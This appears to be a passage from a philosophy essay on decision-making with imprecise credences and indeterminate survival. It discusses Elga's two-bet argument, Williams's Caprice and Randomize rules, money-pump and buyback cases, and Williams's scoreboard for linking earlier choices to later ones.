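The argument depends mostly on the second premise, that you may not refuse both bets. Taking both would leave you better off whatever the weather, and you can see this in advance. The premise doesn't require you to take both, since one bet alone may be worth more to you. If you are 90 per cent sure of rain, for example, Bet B alone is worth 12.50 dollars to you, which is better than the certain 5 dollars from taking both. Elga offers no further argument to someone who disagrees, but asks them to imagine the case vividly.

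Levi disagreed. He held that a rational agent need not use the same probabilities in two different decisions, and that requiring this would impose "an excessive rigidity" on our judgments. The statistician and philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld recalled hearing that General Marshall defined a coward as someone who would accept neither a bet on an event nor a bet against it at odds of 1:2. Seidenfeld couldn't say whether this was cowardice, but he was sure that cowards may be rational.

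They can resist the argument partly because someone who refuses both bets has only forgone a sure gain. In a Dutch book, the standard way of showing that someone's credences are incoherent, a person accepts a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Elga compares his pair to a Dutch book in reverse, since the two bets together guarantee a gain. Someone who refuses both ends up no richer or poorer. They can be criticized for missing out on 5 dollars, but that is a weaker charge than having paid 5 dollars for nothing.

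### The investment and the loan

We can move the example to the Cabinet. Before Alpha goes in, a broker offers him an investment that costs him 10 now and pays Omega 25 later. The broker then offers him a loan that gives him 15 now and costs Omega 25 later. Alpha cares only about himself, so the later payments count for him if he is Omega and don't count if he isn't. (His years after the Cabinet are worth the same whatever he signs, so we can leave them out.)

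| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Both contracts | +5 | +5 |
| Investment only | +15 | −10 |
| Loan only | −10 | +15 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

These are Elga's numbers, with "Alpha survives" in place of H. The investment is Bet B and the loan is Bet A. If Alpha signs both, Omega receives 25 and pays out 25, so Omega breaks even. Alpha gives up 10 and gets 15, so he gains 5 before he enters the Cabinet, when it is still determinate who he is.

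An agent who gives survival a single weight *p* will never miss out on this money by refusing both the investment and the loan. The investment is worth 25*p* − 10, so the agent takes it if *p* is above 0.4. The loan is worth 15 − 25*p*, so the agent takes it if *p* is below 0.6. A follower of Parfit with a weight of 0.7 takes only the investment, and one with 0.5 takes both.

If Alpha applies Caprice afresh to each offer, it lets him refuse the investment, refuse the loan a minute later, and end up with nothing. Refusing the investment is best if he doesn't survive, since the investment would cost him 10 and benefit somebody else. Refusing the loan is best if he survives, since he would have to repay more than he borrowed. He gets both offers before the Cabinet, so he can't excuse the two refusals by saying that a different person made one of them.

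If Randomize is also applied afresh to each choice, Alpha has a definite chance of refusing both the investment and the loan. If he survives on a share *k* of the sharpenings, he refuses the investment with chance 1 − *k* and the loan with chance *k*. If the two choices are independent, he refuses both with chance *k*(1 − *k*), which is one in four when the sharpenings are evenly split. So an agent who follows this version of Randomize will sometimes miss the sure gain, whereas Caprice only allows an agent to miss it.

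### Looking ahead to the second offer

One can reply to Elga by accepting that refusing both bets is irrational but denying that every rule for imprecise credences allows it. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend the rule of maximising minimum expected utility. Under this rule, you find each option's lowest expected value across the members of your set and choose the option whose lowest value is highest.

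Under the rule, you would refuse either bet if it were the only offer, but you take both if you know that both are coming. With a credence of 10 to 80 per cent, Bet A alone has a minimum expected value of −5 and Bet B alone has one of −7.50, while refusing both is worth 0. If you have already taken Bet A, adding Bet B gives you a certain 5, whereas refusing it leaves you with Bet A alone, at −5, so you take it. If you have refused Bet A, you compare Bet B alone, at −7.50, with 0, so you refuse it. You can work this out before you decide about Bet A. Taking Bet A leads to 5 and refusing it leads to 0, so you take both bets.

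Elga concedes the point in his errata. He had written that a rule of this kind can allow an agent to refuse both bets, but he now says that his criticisms don't apply to it. His argument relies on ruling out every available rule, so his conclusion doesn't follow unless there is some other reason to reject this one.

The reasoning carries over to Alpha. The investment alone and the loan alone each have a minimum of −10. If he has signed the investment, he signs the loan to make sure of the 5. If he hasn't, he refuses the loan. Foreseeing this, he signs both. Adding intermediate weights between 0 and 1 doesn't change the result, because the expected value at such a weight lies between the values at 0 and 1 and so can't be a new minimum. The rule also works as a second step after Caprice. Once he has signed the investment, Caprice allows him to accept or refuse the loan, and he should accept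 by the worst-case comparison. He then sees that signing the investment leads to +5 on every sharpening and refusing it leads to 0.

But if Williams adopts this solution, he no longer models the inconstant agent he set out to describe. An Alpha who always maximises his minimum is the pessimist who rejects the original broker's offer every time.

Another problem, which Elga also reports, is that the rule sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information. The same problem arises in the Cabinet if Alpha is offered a contract that becomes the investment if a fair coin lands heads and the loan if it lands tails. Before the toss, the contract is worth 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × (−10) = 2.5 on either sharpening, so Alpha should sign. If he sees the coin first, he faces either the investment or the loan alone, each with a minimum of −10, and refuses it. Knowing that he would refuse, he should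 pay up to 2.5 to avoid seeing the coin before he signs. Yet the information is worth having on either sharpening. If he survives, for example, he could sign only on heads, which is worth 7.5 on average.

Other replies question Elga's assumptions about what a series of choices must be like. Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that these assumptions are too strong and that an agent with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Jake Chandler argues in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp* that Elga hasn't shown that only precise credences satisfy his principle of sequential choice. Chandler also doubts the principle itself, and finds that at least one imprecise theory, but not all of them, satisfies a slightly weaker one.

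These doubts about the principle also apply to Alpha, but Williams doesn't share them. He assumes that a finite series of acts, each worth choosing, should itself be worth choosing. He knows this is controversial, and mentions that Seidenfeld accepts a rule on which a rational agent sometimes takes a path that is worse than another whatever happens. But Williams wants his rules for single choices to produce a series worth choosing, so he treats refusing both contracts as a failure to be explained or prevented.

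If Alpha follows Caprice, foresight alone doesn't stop him from refusing both the investment and the loan. Suppose he knows that he will refuse the loan whether or not he invests. Investing then gives him +15 or −10, and not investing gives him 0. Not investing is best on the non-survival sharpenings, so he may refuse the investment, knowing that he will end up with nothing. Foresight helps someone who maximises the minimum because their response to the loan depends on whether they have the investment, and Caprice creates no such dependence.

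Looking ahead is even less useful under Randomize. If Alpha has an even chance of taking the loan whether or not he signs the investment, signing is worth +10 on average if he survives and −2.5 if he doesn't. Refusing the investment is worth −5 if he survives and +7.5 if he doesn't. Signing is still better on one sharpening and refusing on the other, so he chooses at random, as he would have done without considering the loan.

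### Treating an imprecise credence as vague

Other replies bring the two subjects closer together by treating imprecise credence as a case of vagueness. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that Elga's argument fails if we understand imprecise credence this way. Susanna Rinard develops a decision theory along these lines in *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities*. She treats the credence functions in an agent's set as sharpenings and applies supervaluation to claims about what the agent may do. An act is determinately permissible if it is permissible on every function and determinately impermissible if it is permissible on none. If it is permissible on only some, it is indeterminate whether the act is permissible.

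On this view, it is indeterminate for each bet whether you may refuse it. But refusing both is impermissible on every member of the set, so it is determinate that you ought not to do so. The permissive rules go wrong by treating an option that is permissible on some member as simply permissible. They therefore permit you to refuse each bet, and nothing in them rules out refusing both.

The reply applies to Alpha even more directly, since nobody needs to be persuaded that his case involves indeterminacy. It is also close to Williams's own view that investing and rejecting are only weakly permissible. We can add that if Alpha refuses both contracts, he has determinately done something he ought not to have done. If he survives, his mistake was refusing the investment, and otherwise it was refusing the loan.

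However, this gives Alpha little help if he has refused the investment and the broker now offers him the loan. It is still indeterminate whether he ought to sign, just as it would be if he had never been offered the investment. He knows that refusing both offers would involve a mistake, but on the survival sharpenings he has already made it, and refusing the loan is now correct. So Rinard's theory rules out the pair of refusals but gives him no reason to act differently at the second offer. One could add a rule that his earlier choice limits his later one, but Elga objects to such rules on separate grounds. Or one could follow Moss in defending an agent who changes their mind between the two offers.

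### The sure gain as a compromise

The comparison with imprecise credence fails when it comes to the certain 5 dollars. In Elga's version, taking both bets is a good plan for someone whose credence in rain is between 40 and 60 per cent, because the certain 5 dollars is then worth more than either bet alone. A credence of 10 to 80 per cent includes this range, so taking both is best on some credences in the set. If we apply Caprice to whole plans, it permits Bet A only, Bet B only or both, and forbids refusing both, which is the verdict Elga wants.

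Alpha's set contains no members between 0 and 1. If he survives, his best plan is to sign only the investment, and if he doesn't, it is to sign only the loan. In either case the best plan brings him 15. Signing both is never the best plan, so Caprice, applied to whole plans, forbids him to sign both and collect the sure gain, just as it forbids him to sign neither and miss it. Elga says that a rational agent takes at least one of the bets, and on all of Williams's sharpenings Alpha should take exactly one.

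So the certain 5 is a compromise of the same kind as the cheap treatment for the borderline patient. If Alpha refuses both contracts, a critic who takes no side on his survival can still say that one refusal was a mistake. But if he signs both, the critic can likewise say that one signing was a mistake, because on every sharpening one of the contracts was a waste of money. To explain why refusing both is worse, the critic has to compare the totals. Signing both leaves Alpha 5 better off, whichever answer about his survival is right.

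Williams acknowledges that leaving out the averages contributes to his theory's difficulties with choices over time. Putting them back would restore the parallel with Elga and make signing both permissible. But it would also bring back the intermediate credences that are wrong on every sharpening, and remove the ban on compromise. Alpha could still refuse both if he applied Caprice afresh to each offer, because the rule would let him act on a weight of 0 at the first offer and a weight of 1 at the second.

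This might be a reason to distrust the ban. If a friend were about to enter the Cabinet, many people would advise him to sign both contracts and take the extra 5. Williams would presumably answer that they are treating indeterminacy as ignorance. Alpha knows who will receive every payment, and it is unsettled only whether some of those payments count as his. This answer is coherent, but it makes Elga's case harder for Williams to deal with than for Levi, who can recommend the plan that secures the money.

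### How much an agent can forgo

More evidence about the weather can reduce the problem in Elga's version, but more evidence cannot reduce it for Alpha. The difference is clearest when the size of the sure gain varies. Suppose an investment costs 1 now and pays 25 later, and a loan gives 24 now and costs 25 later. Signing both gives Alpha a sure 23. But refusing the investment is best if he doesn't survive, and refusing the loan is best if he does. So Caprice, applied to each offer separately, permits him to refuse both and forgo the 23, which is nearly the whole stake.

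A person with a credence of 10 to 80 per cent in rain couldn't do this with the matching bets. Every member of their set gives rain more than 4 per cent, and so favours the bet that corresponds to the investment. Every member also gives it less than 96 per cent, and so favours the other bet too, so Caprice requires them to take both. In general, if a credence runs from *a* to *b* and the later payment in each contract is 25, the largest sure gain one can permissibly refuse is 25 × (*b* − *a*). For 10 to 80 per cent this is 17.50. If better forecasts narrow the credence to between 50 and 55 per cent, it falls to 1.25.

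Alpha's values of 0 and 1 are as far apart as they can be, and no forecast brings them closer. Changing the dials on the Cabinet doesn't help much either, because even if he survives on 99 per cent of the sharpenings, the remaining 1 per cent is enough to make refusing the investment permissible. A setting at which he determinately survives would remove the problem, but only by removing the indeterminacy.

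This difference doesn't block the argument, since Elga stipulates that no evidence arrives between the two offers. But it does affect how someone who refuses both can defend doing so. A person who is unsure about the rain can say that they prefer not to bet until they know more, and the next day they can find out which bet they should have taken. Alpha can't say this, because he has no further evidence to wait for. Someone who interviews Omega afterwards can establish that Alpha passed up a gain of 5, but there will still be no answer to which contract he should have signed.

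### The missing alternative of a precise credence

Elga's conclusion leaves people with imprecise credences free to adopt precise ones. He stresses that several credences may be rational given the same evidence, as long as each is precise. So a person who can't decide between 10 and 80 per cent might settle on 50 and avoid the trouble with the two bets.

Alpha could also settle on a credence of 50 per cent in his survival, and he would then sign both contracts. But on Williams's picture, that credence is wrong on every sharpening, and the only precise credences that aren't determinately wrong are 0 and 1. So if Elga's argument succeeded here, Alpha would have to be certain that he survives or certain that he doesn't, though the facts favour neither. That is a much stranger requirement than having to be 50 per cent confident of rain.

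The argument would also leave the indeterminacy in place. In the weather case, refuting imprecise credences removes the state that caused the trouble, and other arguments that depend on such a state fail too. A July 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, uses Elga's conclusion in this way to set aside an argument that impartial altruists have no justification for preferring any action to any other, because that argument relies on imprecise probabilities. In Alpha's case, the argument could at most refute Williams's account of Alpha's beliefs. If the Cabinet makes Alpha's survival indeterminate, it does so whatever he believes, and he still has to answer the broker.

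## How permitted choices add up to a determinate loss

When Alpha refuses both the investment and the loan, he ends the day as rich as he began it, and someone could call his refusals cautious. Williams describes another pair of offers, in which Alpha can pay money and get nothing in return.

### The buyback

Suppose Alpha accepts the original offer and pays his 100 dollars. Before he enters the Cabinet, the broker returns and proposes cancelling the contract. Alpha would get 50 dollars back, and nobody would receive any riches. Fifty dollars buys a mediocre party, worth 5 utils instead of 10.

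| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the first offer | +10 | −90 |
| Invest and keep the contract | +100 | −100 |
| Invest and cancel | +5 | −95 |

Caprice permits Alpha to invest, because investing is best if he survives. Once he has paid, he can no longer reach the top row, and only the other two remain. If he survives, cancelling means giving up riches for a mediocre party, so he should keep the contract. If he doesn't survive, the riches would go to somebody else, so he loses nothing by taking the 50 dollars. Cancelling is therefore best on the non-survival sharpenings, and Caprice permits that as well.

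An Alpha who invests and then cancels has given the broker 50 dollars for nothing. He ends up with +5 or −95, when he could have had +10 or −90 by sending the broker away at the start. He is 5 utils worse off either way, so the loss is determinate. He can defend the investment only by assuming that he survives, and the cancellation only by assuming that he doesn't.

Alpha also lost 5 by refusing both the investment and the loan, but in that case only signing both would have been better on every sharpening, and Caprice forbids that compromise as a whole plan. Here he only had to keep his money by rejecting the broker's first offer. That is the best whole plan if Alpha doesn't survive, so Williams can say, without recommending a compromise, that Alpha should have done something better.

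The broker could also offer a refund of only one dollar. Caprice would still permit Alpha to cancel and lose the other 99, because any refund is better than none on the non-survival sharpenings. The broker could then offer him the original contract again, and Caprice would permit Alpha to repeat the cycle as many times as he can afford.

### Forced, permitted or likely

A rule can force an agent to lose, permit the agent to lose, or make a loss likely.

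In the classic money pump, someone's preferences force her into a loss. Suppose she prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and will pay a cent to swap any drink for one she prefers. She starts with tea, pays to swap it for juice, then for coffee, then for tea again, and ends up with the drink she started with and three cents less. She strictly prefers each drink she is offered to the one she has, so if she follows her preferences one at a time, she has to make every swap.

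Caprice permits Alpha to take this loss but doesn't require it. He can avoid it by rejecting the first offer, or by investing and keeping the contract. A defender could therefore say that this isn't much of an objection. A traffic rule that lets you turn left at every junction lets you drive in circles all day, but we would blame the driver for that. The reply is fair if Caprice is one rule among several. It is weaker if Caprice is meant to be a complete account of what a rational agent may do, since then we have no other rule by which to criticise Alpha.

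Williams points out that two acts can each be permissible when doing both isn't. It may be fine for you to be in a relationship with either of two people, but typically not with both at once. So he finds the buyback case "intuitively awkward" but not contradictory. It is awkward because Caprice still permits the cancellation after the investment has happened and Alpha is fully aware of it. We then have to say that the same signature is permissible as a way of accepting a buyback and impermissible as the second half of investing and cancelling.

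If Alpha applies Randomize afresh to each offer and the sharpenings are evenly split, he has a one in two chance of investing and then a one in two chance of cancelling, so his chance of the loss is one in four. For any other split the chance is lower and follows the same formula as the chance of refusing both the investment and the loan.

The chance of a loss grows quickly with repetition. Over ten independent rounds at even odds, Alpha has a chance of 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94 per cent, of losing at least once, and on average he loses two and a half times. If he loses even once, he would have done better over the whole series, on every sharpening, by rejecting the offer in that round and changing nothing else. Even if he survives on 99 per cent of the sharpenings, he has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one loss in a hundred rounds.

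Suppose Alpha follows Caprice but habitually keeps whatever he has unless an offer is better on every sharpening. This habit protects him from paying money and getting nothing in return, because he turns down the first contract and so never has anything to sell back. But it also makes him refuse both the investment and the loan, so he forgoes the sure gain.

### Knowing that the second offer is coming

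One might object that Alpha loses only because the broker surprises him. Dougherty (2013), in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, calls this common reply to money-pump arguments the foresight response, on which the agent may see the exploitation coming and refuse to trade at all. He answers with a modified case to which he applies dominance reasoning. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) uses money pumps to defend every axiom of expected utility theory, and its definition of a money pump excludes surprises. The agent must end up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what decision problem it faced.

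The buyback case meets this condition. Suppose Alpha knows about both offers from the start and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that he will cancel. On the survival sharpenings, investing is now worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 5 = 52.5, and rejecting is worth 10. On the non-survival sharpenings, investing is worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × (−95) = −97.5, and rejecting is worth −90. If he survives, investing is worth less than before but still much more than rejecting. So he may still invest under Caprice, and he still has an even chance of investing under Randomize.

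Foresight would help Alpha if he were nearly certain that he would cancel. If he expects to cancel with probability *q*, investing is worth 100 − 95*q* on the survival sharpenings, which falls below 10 only when *q* is above about 0.95. Rejecting is then better on every sharpening, so Caprice forbids him to invest. An Alpha who knows that he always acts on the non-survival sharpenings when he gets a second offer is therefore safe. So is one who is correctly certain that he will keep the contract. An Alpha is at risk if his second choice is still open when he makes the first, and Randomize leaves it open by design.

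A follower of Randomize who survives on very few sharpenings is an exception. If he survives on 1 per cent of them, he has a 99 per cent chance of cancelling. Investing is then worth only about 6 utils on the survival sharpenings, so he rejects the first offer every time. If the broker raises the riches from 100 utils to more than 505, however, investing becomes best on the survival sharpenings again. Alpha will then invest one time in a hundred, and when he does, he will almost always cancel.

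### One fixed weight, and a weight that moves

An agent who gives survival a fixed weight *p* is safe from the buyback. Investing and keeping the contract is worth −100 + 200*p*, and rejecting is worth −90 + 100*p*, so he invests only if *p* is above 0.1. Cancelling is worth −95 + 100*p*, so once he has invested, he cancels only if *p* is below 0.05. No weight satisfies both conditions, so he never invests and then cancels.

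Changing the refund doesn't help the broker. Suppose the broker refunds enough for a party worth *r* utils. Alpha cancels only if *r* is greater than 100*p*, and he invested only because 100*p* was greater than 10. So Alpha cancels only if *r* is greater than 10, and so gets back more than he paid. This is an advantage of Parfit's view, on which Alpha's concern for Omega has a fixed strength, and it holds whether that strength is 0.2 or 0.7.

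Moderate weights don't protect Alpha from a determinate loss unless he keeps the same weight each time. If he follows Moss's revised rule and may choose a new weight for each choice, he can invest on a weight of 0.11 and then cancel on a weight of 0.04. Neither weight is extreme, and he might hardly notice the change, but he loses 5 utils on every sharpening.

The less Alpha's weight changes, the less he can lose in one round. Suppose the prize is worth 100 utils and the broker can set any price. With a weight of 0.5, Alpha will give up as much as 50 utils of present enjoyment for the contract. If his weight then drops to 0.4, he will sell it back for anything above 40. So he can lose almost 10 utils, which is the value of the prize multiplied by the change in his weight. If his weight rises instead, the broker can cause the same loss with a loan, first paying Alpha to put Omega in debt and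 later charging him more to cancel the debt. Caprice allows a change from 1 to 0, so Alpha can lose almost the full value of the prize. Moss's rule allows the same change and all the smaller ones.

### Careers, friends and merit

Alpha can lose in this way because he has two rankings of his options. Philosophers have discussed the same pattern of loss for agents with incomplete preferences, who for some pair of options neither prefer one to the other nor are indifferent between them.

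Gustafsson (2016), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, discusses a choice between a career as a clarinettist and a career in law. It seems reasonable neither to prefer one career to the other nor to be indifferent between them. If you were indifferent, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer should settle the matter, and it doesn't seem to. Call the law career A, the same career with the higher salary A-plus, and the clarinet career B. You prefer A-plus to A, but B is comparable with neither. Suppose you have an offer of A-plus. You may give it up for B, since you don't prefer A-plus to B. You may then give up B for A, since you don't prefer B to A. You end up with the law career you started with, but without the higher salary.

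The buyback has the same structure. The full party is A-plus, the mediocre party is A, and the contract is B. The full party is better than the mediocre one on every sharpening. The contract is better than both parties if Alpha survives and worse than both if he doesn't, so it is indeterminate how either party compares with the contract, despite the difference of 5 utils between them.

Ruth Chang calls this kind of sequence a "merit pump", because what the agent loses need not be money. She holds that some options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. She also holds that choices among such options face constraints that apply to the choices as a group. Williams suspects his own analysis would suit people who think incomparability is indeterminacy about value, but Chang argues against equating the two.

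Moral choices can have this structure too. Dougherty (2013), in *Vague Value*, asks how many strangers you may leave unsaved to save a friend. A few seems acceptable and very many doesn't, but there seems to be no exact limit, and thirteen might be a borderline case. Dougherty doesn't discuss pumps in this essay, but we can build one from his example. In this version, a lifeboat pilot is on her way to thirteen drowning strangers, with a first-aid kit that would spare one of them some pain. She turns back to save her friend, then changes her mind, and the kit falls overboard as she turns round again. If she still reaches the strangers in time, the result is determinately worse than if she had never turned, yet each turn was right on some way of setting the limit.

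Dougherty also argues that moral vagueness is different from incommensurability. There is arguably no precise point in an embryo's development at which it becomes wrong to destroy it, but it is hard to say which two values would be incommensurable in this case. If Michelangelo and Mozart are incommensurable in creativity, we can imagine a series of less and less creative Michelangelos. The last ones are clearly less creative than Mozart, but no sharp line separates them from those who can't be compared with him. So even someone who believes in incommensurability needs a separate account of borderline cases. A pump works in either kind of case, as long as the agent is permitted to choose either option and a small improvement to one doesn't settle the choice.

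Dougherty also makes a point that bears on whether Alpha has a real problem. If you are wondering whether to call a reddish-orange patch "red", and you learn that the conventions for the word don't settle it, you should stop worrying, because you know what the patch looks like and there is nothing more to find out. But if you are wondering whether you may destroy a nineteen-week fetus, and you learn that the conventions for "permissible" don't settle it, you still have to decide what to do. Alpha's question is about a descriptive matter, like the colour of the patch, but it leaves him with a practical problem, as the question about the fetus does, because he wants good things to happen to *himself* and the facts don't settle who that is.

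Dougherty allows that colours can raise a weaker sort of practical problem. If someone orders you to bring the red object, and two objects are both borderline red, you can't comply, but you should realise that you have been given a bad command. A follower of Parfit could say the same about Alpha's wish to benefit himself, but as long as Alpha has that wish, the broker can take his money.

Some money-pump arguments depend on whether we describe such preferences as incomplete or as indeterminate. According to Gustafsson, the money-pump argument that rational preferences must be transitive fails if rational preferences may be incomplete, but works if they must be complete and may be indeterminate. Alpha's preferences are indeterminate. He has a complete and transitive ranking of the three outcomes on each sharpening, so an argument for transitivity doesn't show that anything is wrong with either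 ranking. He loses money because he acts on one ranking and then on the other.

An argument for completeness comes closer to his case, and Gustafsson offers one in the 2022 book. According to the blog post *On Money-Pump Arguments*, he admits that it is technically an "almost-money-pump". The label is reasonable, since the agent is permitted to make each losing swap but also to decline it. The case against Caprice is the same kind of argument. It shows that an agent who follows the rule is exploitable in the permissive sense, but showing that such an agent is irrational would take a further premise.

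### What a loss shows about rationality

In *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, Mongin (2012) divides the classic argument into two steps. The first is that an agent with cyclical preferences is open to exploitation, and the second is that such an agent can't be rational. Philosophers have disputed both. For Caprice, the first step is just arithmetic if "open to exploitation" means that the rule permits the loss, but the second is harder to establish.

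Buying something and then selling it for less can be sensible if you learn something in between. If you buy an umbrella for 20 dollars, hear a better forecast and sell it for 10, you are 10 dollars worse off, whatever the weather, than if you had never bought it, but each decision may have been reasonable given what you knew at the time. Alpha can't defend his loss this way, because he knew about both offers from the start and learned nothing about the Cabinet or Omega between them. The broker's profit motive doesn't matter either, since Alpha could lose the same 50 dollars to an honest shop that sells contracts at full price and gives half refunds.

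Levi would not accept even this as a proof of irrationality. As *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* (2006) reports, he thought that an argument from practical losses is valid only if it concerns choices made at a single time. Caprice passes that test. If the broker offers the full party, the contract and the mediocre party together, Alpha may choose either of the first two. He may not choose the mediocre party, because it isn't best on any sharpening, and he can get it only by choosing twice.

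The 2006 paper questions Levi's position, but exploitability can also be poor evidence of irrationality because you can be exploitable even when your present opinion is perfectly reasonable. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) compares cyclical preferences with violations of Reflection, roughly the principle that your present confidence in a claim should match the confidence you expect to have later. Suppose you know that you will be drunk tonight and far too confident that you can drive home safely. A bookmaker who knows this could offer you bets now and tonight that together lose you money however the drive turns out. It would be silly to avoid the loss by adopting the drunk's confidence in advance. *Money Pump with Foresight* also suggests that the rationality of actions is a local requirement and not a global one, which would let us assess each of Alpha's choices separately.

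These replies defend Alpha against the charge that one of his choices was irrational in itself, but they help him less as someone who cares about how things turn out. The drunk can blame a faulty opinion, whereas Alpha was sober both times and endorses the rule he followed. Looking back on the two signatures, he will agree that he should have done something else, although he can't say which signature was the mistake. A theory that permits the buyback loss also fails to meet Williams's own standard for a series of choices.

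Randomize is in a worse position, because it requires Alpha to take the risk. If the sharpenings are evenly split, he rejects the first offer half of the time, keeps the contract a quarter of the time, and cancels it a quarter of the time. He would do better by an average of 1.25 utils per round on every sharpening if he instead rejected the first offer three quarters of the time and kept the contract the rest of the time. We can make this comparison before the broker says anything, so even someone who distrusts arguments about series of choices has a reason not to adopt independent randomizing as a policy.

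## Letting earlier choices limit later ones

Each of Alpha's two signatures in the buyback is best on some sharpening, but no sharpening makes both best. An obvious repair is to stop assessing the signatures one at a time. Several rules do this, and they differ in what Alpha must keep track of between the two offers.

### Judging the whole series

Weatherson's version of Caprice permits a series of acts if and only if the whole series is best on at least one sharpening. In the buyback, the best series is to invest and keep the contract if Alpha survives, and to reject the first offer if he doesn't. Investing and then cancelling isn't best on either kind of sharpening, so the rule forbids it. Elga adapts a proposal of this kind, which he calls Sequence, from Weatherson and the philosopher Caspar Hare. On his version, a series of acts can be irrational even though every act in it is rational.

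This gives the right verdict on a finished series, but it is less helpful to someone in the middle of one. When the broker comes back with 50 dollars, Alpha could take Sequence as permission to sign or as a warning not to. Williams concludes that an agent who wants to avoid such violations has to keep its later acts consistent with its earlier ones.

Randomize can be repaired in a similar way. If the sharpenings are evenly split, Alpha should have an even chance of acting on either answer, but his choices at the two offers don't have to be independent. He could pick a sharpening at random before the first offer and act on it throughout. Half the time he would reject the broker, and the other half he would invest and keep the contract. He would never invest and then cancel, a loss that independent choices lead to one time in four.

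However, Alpha doesn't know which offers he will get. To choose a whole series in advance, he would need a hyperplan, a complete plan of what to do in every choice that might arise. Williams doesn't dispute that this would be good advice for an agent who could adopt one, but he thinks ordinary people can't, any more than he can hit a bullseye from twenty metres with a dart. In his view, a theory can tell us which act is best even if we could never have worked it out ourselves, but the act has to be one we are able to perform.

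A referee suggested that an ideal adviser could choose the hyperplan for us and tell us only the next step. Williams replied that the same step can belong to both an excellent plan and a dreadful one. For example, investing is fine if Alpha keeps the contract but a mistake if he later cancels it. So the adviser shouldn't just tell him to invest unless she has some assurance about what he will do next.

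Michael Caie pointed out that an agent could keep to a hyperplan more easily by adopting the beliefs and desires that would justify it and basing each choice on them. This would be simple for Alpha, who would only have to act as if he were certain to survive, or as if he were certain not to. So keeping to a hyperplan is less superhuman than the comparison with darts suggests, at least when only one question is indeterminate. But Alpha would have to settle that question before any offer required him to.

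### How the scoreboard works

Williams's scoreboard lets an agent commit itself gradually. It is a record of which sharpenings are still live, and it works as follows:

1. At the start, every sharpening is live.
2. An act is "dynamically permissible" if it is best on at least one live sharpening.
3. When the agent acts, every sharpening on which that act was not permissible comes off the board.
4. The agent makes its next choice using only the sharpenings that remain.

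In the buyback, Alpha starts with both survival and non-survival sharpenings, so he may invest or reject. If he invests, the non-survival sharpenings are ruled out, because investing wasn't best on any of them. When the broker offers to cancel, only survival sharpenings remain. Keeping the contract is worth +100 on these and cancelling +5, so Alpha has to keep it. Lowering the refund to a dollar makes no difference, and the broker can't start the cycle again.

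The scoreboard works because there is at least one sharpening on which everything Alpha has done is acceptable. If a series is acceptable when each of its steps is, then his series ranks first on that sharpening, so no other series can be better on every sharpening.

The protection depends on Alpha making the choice himself. Suppose he lets a coin flip settle the first offer, although Caprice forbids this, and he invests because of the result. Flipping a coin doesn't favour either answer about his survival, so both kinds of sharpening remain open and he may still accept the buyback. Williams calls this a practical difference between choosing at random and choosing to flip a coin, since only the first limits what Alpha does later.

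### Chances that depend on earlier choices

Randomize needs a matching change, and Williams illustrates it with an abstract case. An agent first chooses whether to do A and then chooses whether to do B. Doing both would be a sure loss. The sharpenings divide as follows:

| Series | Share of sharpenings that favour it |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0 |
| B only | 0.2 |
| A only | 0.3 |
| Neither | 0.5 |

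At the first choice, the agent does A with chance 0.3 and refrains with chance 0.7. If it does A, only the sharpenings that favour A alone remain, so it is certain to refrain from B. If it refrains from A, those sharpenings are removed and the rest add up to 0.7. B is best on 0.2 of that 0.7, so the agent does B with chance 2/7 and refrains with chance 5/7.

Each series still gets its original share. The chance of A only is 0.3, the chance of B only is 0.7 × 2/7 = 0.2, and the chance of neither is 0.7 × 5/7 = 0.5. The overall chance of B is therefore 0.2, and the overall chance of refraining from B is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. The published paper gives 0.5 for both, which is a slip. If the agent had made two independent choices at the original odds, the chance of doing both A and B would have been 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

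This is ordinary conditional probability, applied to sharpenings instead of evidence. Someone who considers only one choice at a time can use it to have the same chance of following each series of choices as someone who picked a whole series at random before starting.

Williams also tests the rule on the forced-march sorites, in which someone goes along a row of patches from red to orange and has to say whether each one is red. Suppose there are 99 borderline patches and 100 places to draw the line. Someone following the rule has a 99/100 chance of calling the first patch red. Doing so rules out one of the places, so their chance of calling the next patch red is 98/99. Even after calling 90 patches red, they have a 9/10 chance of calling the 91st red. If they had seen that patch first, the chance would have been only 9/100.

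The two figures are consistent because the chance of calling all of the first 90 patches red is only one in ten, and 1/10 × 9/10 is 9/100. So the model explains why someone who has just called a patch red feels pressure to say the same about the next one, which looks no different. This impressed Williams because he had designed the scoreboard for other purposes.

But people don't always keep to their earlier verdicts. The philosopher Diana Raffman has discussed how someone who finally calls a patch "not red" will often, if asked again, say the same about the previous few patches, which they had just called red. The scoreboard model rules this out, because the earlier answers removed every sharpening on which those patches aren't red. Williams acknowledges the difficulty and treats his model as a baseline. So the forced march is some evidence that people's earlier choices influence their later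 ones, but not that those choices can't be revised.

### Changing the record without changing the belief

Before Williams published the scoreboard, Elga objected to a similar rule that he called Narrow. Under Narrow, when you act, you drop from your state of belief every probability function that didn't support the act. Suppose your credence in rain ranges from 10 to 80 per cent and you refuse Bet A, which pays if it stays dry. Your credence then narrows to 60 to 80 per cent, so you accept Bet B when it is offered. This prevents you from refusing both bets.

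Elga objects that you would be changing your mind about the weather without any evidence. Suppose your credence in rain is wide enough that you may wear either an uncomfortable rain poncho or a suede jacket that water would ruin. Under Narrow, you become confident of rain if you put on the poncho and confident of dry weather if you put on the jacket. But what you wear doesn't affect the weather, and you can't sense rain through your choice of clothes.

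Alpha's case would be at least as strange, because paying the broker 100 dollars would make him certain that he will survive the Cabinet, though he would have learned nothing about the machine or Omega.

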